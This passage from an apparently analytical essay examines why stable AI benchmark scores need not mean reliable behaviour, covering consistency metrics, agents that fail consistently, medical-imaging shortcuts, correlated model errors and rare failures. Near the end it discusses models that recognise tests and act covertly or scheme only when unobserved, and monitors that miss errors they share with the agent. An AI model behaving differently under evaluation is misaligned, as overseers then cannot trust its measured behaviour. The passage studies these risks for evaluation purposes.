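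This weakens the claim by Rabanser and colleagues that their measures are independent of accuracy. It may also explain part of their result on model size, but probably not everything. By this reasoning, consistency should be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, as the researchers also expected, but on GAIA it usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder.

One remedy is to compare the variance with the largest possible at the agent's own accuracy. The measure then becomes

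$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}{a(1-a)}$$

This reverses the order of the two agents, giving the small one 0.44 and the large one 0.60. An appendix to the paper describes outcome consistency in this way, but the formula in its main table always divides by 0.25, the largest variance at any accuracy. Under the appendix's version, however, an agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score zero, because its rare failures are completely unpredictable. Reports of outcome consistency should therefore also include pass^k and accuracy.

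The small number of tasks limits the comparison further. If half of an agent's tasks have an outcome consistency of 1, a quarter 0.36 and a quarter 0.04, the standard error of the average is 0.03 on GAIA's 165 tasks but 0.08 on the 26 from τ-bench. A difference of 0.1 between two models on τ-bench could easily be due to chance, and so could a modest trend over time. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do, and that a different scaffold could change the results. They add that testing at a temperature of zero may overestimate reliability if an agent needs a higher temperature for its best accuracy.

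### Will accuracy make the question obsolete?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, just as a perfectly accurate classifier treats all groups equally. But current agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach 100%, accuracy alone will not distinguish an erratic agent from a predictable one.

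The reply is convincing at 80% accuracy, where outcome consistency can range from 0.36 to 1. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency can vary almost not at all, but agents can still differ widely over repeated use. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pass^100 of 37%, while one that always fails the same 1% of tasks and passes the rest has a pass^100 of 99%.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A program for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. They also think that how consistent an agent must be depends on supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant if a person checks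 its work but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

These results cover models released up to mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues noted that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they doubt progress will be linear because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 independent tasks has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

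## When stable performance is not reliable behaviour

A system can repeat its results almost perfectly and still be useless, because those results may be wrong. Its score can also stay steady because the test misses the failures that matter. A developer who measures only the spread of scores will notice neither problem.

### Consistent failure

A system that always fails has no variance. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found agents like this when they tested 13 recent models from six providers on 97 problems in industrial quality control. In many of the problems, what the agent may do next depends on the result of a check. For example, the agent has to confirm that a production process is stable before calculating a capability index, which measures how well the products stay within their specifications. If the process is unstable, the index is meaningless, and the agent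 should look for the cause instead.

Eighteen of the problems required agents to change course like this, and each agent attempted each problem three times. Only two of the 13 agents solved any of these problems in all three attempts, and the best agent did so for two problems. Eight agents failed all 54 of their attempts. In 216 of the 234 first attempts, the agent calculated capability indices although the process had failed the stability check.

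Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the eight. It never solved these problems, so its outcome consistency on them was 1, the maximum. On the 48 problems where the right course was to carry on, it succeeded every time on 14 and at least once on 23, but its outcome consistency was 0.75, after correcting for the small number of attempts. The measure therefore makes the agent look less dependable on the 48 problems, even though it could solve some of them.

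Under the strict scoring, an agent fails if it runs a forbidden calculation, even if its report warns readers not to rely on the result. Quality experts therefore reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with a 95% interval of 31% to 61%. So the strict score overstates the practical harm, but much of the problem remains.

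Peng and colleagues also tried different instructions on 32 of the problems. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra. The last column gives the share of problems on which the model's decisions received different scores across three attempts.

| Instructions | Correct when it should stop or change course | Correct when it should carry on | Problems with differing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 81% | 4% |
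| Permission to stop early | 70% | 70% | 12% |
| Rules on when to stop | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Rules and automatic reminders | 47% | 50% | 2% |

The permission-to-stop version had the best balance of correct decisions but also varied the most. A developer who chose the steadiest version would pick the last one, which was right only about half the time in either situation.

### A cue that every run learns

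Retraining cannot expose a structural failure if every run learns the same misleading cue. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, looked for such cues by hiding the part of an image a doctor would examine. They made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. One was the full X-ray, two had the lungs blacked out, and two showed only the lungs. For each version, they trained five networks on different portions of the training data.

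Networks trained and tested on the same version of the X-rays detected effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, with an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.93, even when a black rectangle covered the lungs and everything near them. For pneumonia, an infection of the lungs themselves, networks trained and tested with the lungs covered still reached 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks must have used further information in the uncovered margins.

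The networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs for all five conditions in the study. Part of the difference may arise because some signs of effusion lie outside the outline of the lungs, and because a lung cut out along its edge looks unlike anything in the training data. But a network that relied mainly on the lungs should not do better on images without them.

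This kind of test does not always reveal a problem. In a second experiment, networks trained to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the retina had an AUC of 0.68 on full images and 0.78 when given only the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. Without the disc, the AUC fell to 0.58 or lower.

An earlier case shows how data collection can create a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the approach of several early systems for detecting COVID-19. The positive X-rays in their training set came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. On X-rays from other hospitals, the models lost half their predictive performance.

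One of the cues was the small marker that shows the patient's left or right side. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Two simpler models lost just as much performance at new hospitals, so comparing different designs would not have exposed the problem either. Even testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. The patient's position differed between positive and negative X-rays in much the same way in both of the study's data sets, so a model could use it and still score well on the new images.

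Retraining sometimes reveals a shortcut. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured the images by class, so networks could classify them without learning the shapes. They showed groups of three networks an uncoloured 0, which belonged to none of the classes. The networks tended to give conflicting answers with almost complete confidence, while networks trained without colour were less sure and disagreed less sharply. But when the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a useful warning of a shortcut, but networks that agree may still have learned the same one.

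A more direct approach is to change the input. *RoentMod* uses an image generator to add signs of one disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Existing models then also gave higher probabilities for other diseases, which suggests that they rely on signs that do not belong to the disease they are predicting. Another approach is to examine which parts of an image a network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) compares the importance of image regions in different models, and most of its measures barely changed when the models were retrained with other seeds. This stability is useful because a developer who inspects one run can expect to find much the same shortcut in the others.

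### Different models with the same errors

Engineers often protect against failure by using several systems at once. If three systems each make errors in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, all three fail together in 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of cases. If the systems are identical, they fail together in 5% of cases. The table shows what happens for a yes-or-no decision when the systems share only some of their errors, assuming that the rest are independent.

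| Share of each system's errors common to all three | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Low disagreement between training runs is a bad sign when the runs are meant to correct each other, because they cannot correct errors they share. Runs that share a tenth of their errors are 40 times as likely to fail together.

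Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that agreement on right answers would not affect the result. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

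More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In a statistical fit for the first leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average share about 74% of their wrong answers, while coming from the same company adds only about two points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. People and models are also more likely to choose some wrong options than others. Unless the key is wrong, shared errors still make the models less safe as backups for each other.

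*DMAIC-Bench* contains an example of a shared error outside multiple choice. In one problem, inspectors judged circuit boards so inconsistently that the agents should have stopped after a second check of the inspectors' judgements. All 13 agents calculated the result of that check correctly but went on to analyse the unreliable data.

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. Repeating the test with the same grader would produce the same inflated score.

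In an algorithmic monoculture, many institutions rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose two firms each hire one person, in random order, and one candidate is far better than the rest. A manager recognises her 50% of the time, and an algorithm 70%.

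If both firms rely on their own managers, she gets a job unless both managers miss her, so her chance is 75%. If both use the algorithm, she gets no job when it misses her, so her chance is 70%. Yet neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm on its own. Each has a 35% chance of hiring her if both use it, but a firm that went back to its manager while the other kept the algorithm would have only a 32.5% chance. Both firms therefore keep the algorithm, even though together they are less likely to hire her than if both relied on their managers.

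Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with 60 real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. These figures do not measure injustice by themselves, since 20 perfectly accurate firms looking for the same skills would also interview the same people.

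Kim and colleagues describe a counterargument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. About as many people get jobs, and those who receive offers tend to receive several, so they have more choice about where to work. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market, but leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Both replies concern totals and averages, so they do not answer Creel and Hellman's objection, which is about the person whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason.

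### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A severe failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the ordinary variation between runs. A developer who tests the system on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If customers then use the system for a million tasks, it will fail this way about 100 times.

When a test finds no failures, the measured variance is zero, but the true failure rate need not be. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance equals 5%:

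$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%, so a system with a perfect record could still fail about three in every hundred tasks. Peng and colleagues give a smaller example in which an agent made 20 correct decisions out of 20. Its true rate of correct decisions could be as low as 86%. The bootstrap would give a margin of error of zero, because resampling 20 correct decisions always produces 20 correct decisions.

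The table gives the number of trials needed to rule out other failure rates.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials if no failure occurs | Trials if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Supporting a claim of one failure in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, the trials would take almost six years on one machine. They could be split across many machines, but someone would also have to check three million results for severe failures.

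The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times on each of ten tasks and sees no failures. If the result depends entirely on the task, these 100 runs count as only ten trials, and the limit rises from 3% to 26%. Running more trials also doesn't cover situations the developer left out, such as a customer deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave.

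A developer could try to avoid such large tests by adding a safeguard. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one task out of 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one such error in 1,000, an error gets through once in a million tasks. Testing each part takes only a few thousand trials, although the monitor's trials must all involve dangerous errors. But this assumes that the agent's errors are no harder to catch than those in the monitor's test. If both are language models that share a weakness, and the monitor misses a tenth of the agent's actual errors, one gets through in every 10,000 tasks.

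### Models that behave differently during tests

A large test can also precisely estimate behaviour that occurs only during testing. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, repeating the test will produce the same good score. Developers worry in particular about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from people.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that mattered to the task. The rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after it was trained to reason about written rules against deception. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely,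 so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Such a result could be misleading. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the situations it takes to be real. The rate measured in testing will be 0.4%. If the model takes every situation in actual use to be real, the rate there will be ten times as high, at 4%. Running more tests would make the developer more confident in the 0.4% figure without bringing it closer to the rate in actual use.

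Later assessments have included this concern in their tests. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists evaluation awareness, sabotage and covert actions among the things Apollo examined in Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026. Apollo's July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison. This finding is relative, so if the other models also behave better when they recognise a test, the comparison could show no difference even though all of them act differently in use.

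A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it has recognised a test. The reasoning might leave out a test the model has recognised, or mention tests simply because the training data contained many discussions of them. Developers can get better evidence by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with records of actual use.

Behaviour can also change between testing and use without any deception. In *DMAIC-Bench*, a paragraph telling GPT-6 Astra that it could stop early raised its share of correct decisions to stop or change course from 23% to 79% on the full set of problems. A company that tested the agent with this paragraph but deployed it without the paragraph would get very different behaviour.

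### Spread hidden by procedure

Researchers can make a method look stable by holding fixed whatever would have made it vary, such as the random seed. If Pham and colleagues had reported only their fixed-seed runs of LeNet5, readers would not have known that a quarter of the runs failed when the seeds varied.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results can also make a method look more stable than it is. Suppose a developer trains three models, scores them on ten independent metrics that all have the same true standard deviation σ, and reports the metric with the smallest spread. If scores are normally distributed, the variance estimated from three runs, divided by σ², follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The smallest of ten such values has a median of 0.07, so the reported standard deviation will typically be about 0.26σ, which makes the method look almost four times as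 stable as it is.

The choice of metric can change a conclusion even when there are enough runs. In the sample that experts reviewed for *DMAIC-Bench*, agents were right in 90% of the cases where they should carry on and in 17% of the cases where they should not, a gap of 73 points. When the experts judged the written conclusions instead of the calculations, the figures were 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 points. Both standards are defensible, so a developer who saw the results first could pick whichever suited their argument.

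Peng and colleagues reported both. They also recalculated their overall ranking with 11 other ways of combining the same scores and found that no agent moved by more than two places. Ranking agents only by their decisions changed the order somewhat more. They registered the design of the experiment on instructions before the first run. Steps like these make instability harder to hide, although they do not reduce it.

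### When varied behaviour is wanted

Researchers who measure stability can reply that they never claimed it was proof of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, treat consistency as only one part of reliability. On this view, a system whose results change unpredictably cannot be reliable, but stability alone is not enough, so a system that always fails is not a counterexample.

For success on a task, this follows because accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent whose outcome consistency is below 0.96 must have less than a 99% chance of success on some tasks. But the condition applies only to repeated executions of one model. It does not extend to training runs, because a hospital that never replaces its model does not need another training run to produce a similar one.

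The condition also fails if it refers to a system's outputs instead of its success. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming program should give different ideas each time. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which different language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's answers. A writer who asked several models for ideas would get less variety than she expected, even if every idea was good.

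Variation can also be valuable when people compete. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Raghavan in which a player gains from being accurate and different from the others. Such a player may do better to raise the temperature, or to use a less accurate model than her competitors do, rather than use the most accurate one. In the hiring example, the strong candidate had a better chance with two managers who made different mistakes than with a single, more accurate algorithm.

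In all these cases, people still need some quality to be stable. The writer wants new ideas each time, but wants most of them to be usable. A firm may benefit from judging candidates differently from its competitors, but not from giving the same candidate a different answer each time she applies. The defenders' condition therefore holds only for the property someone relies on, and a developer has to name that property before measuring its spread.
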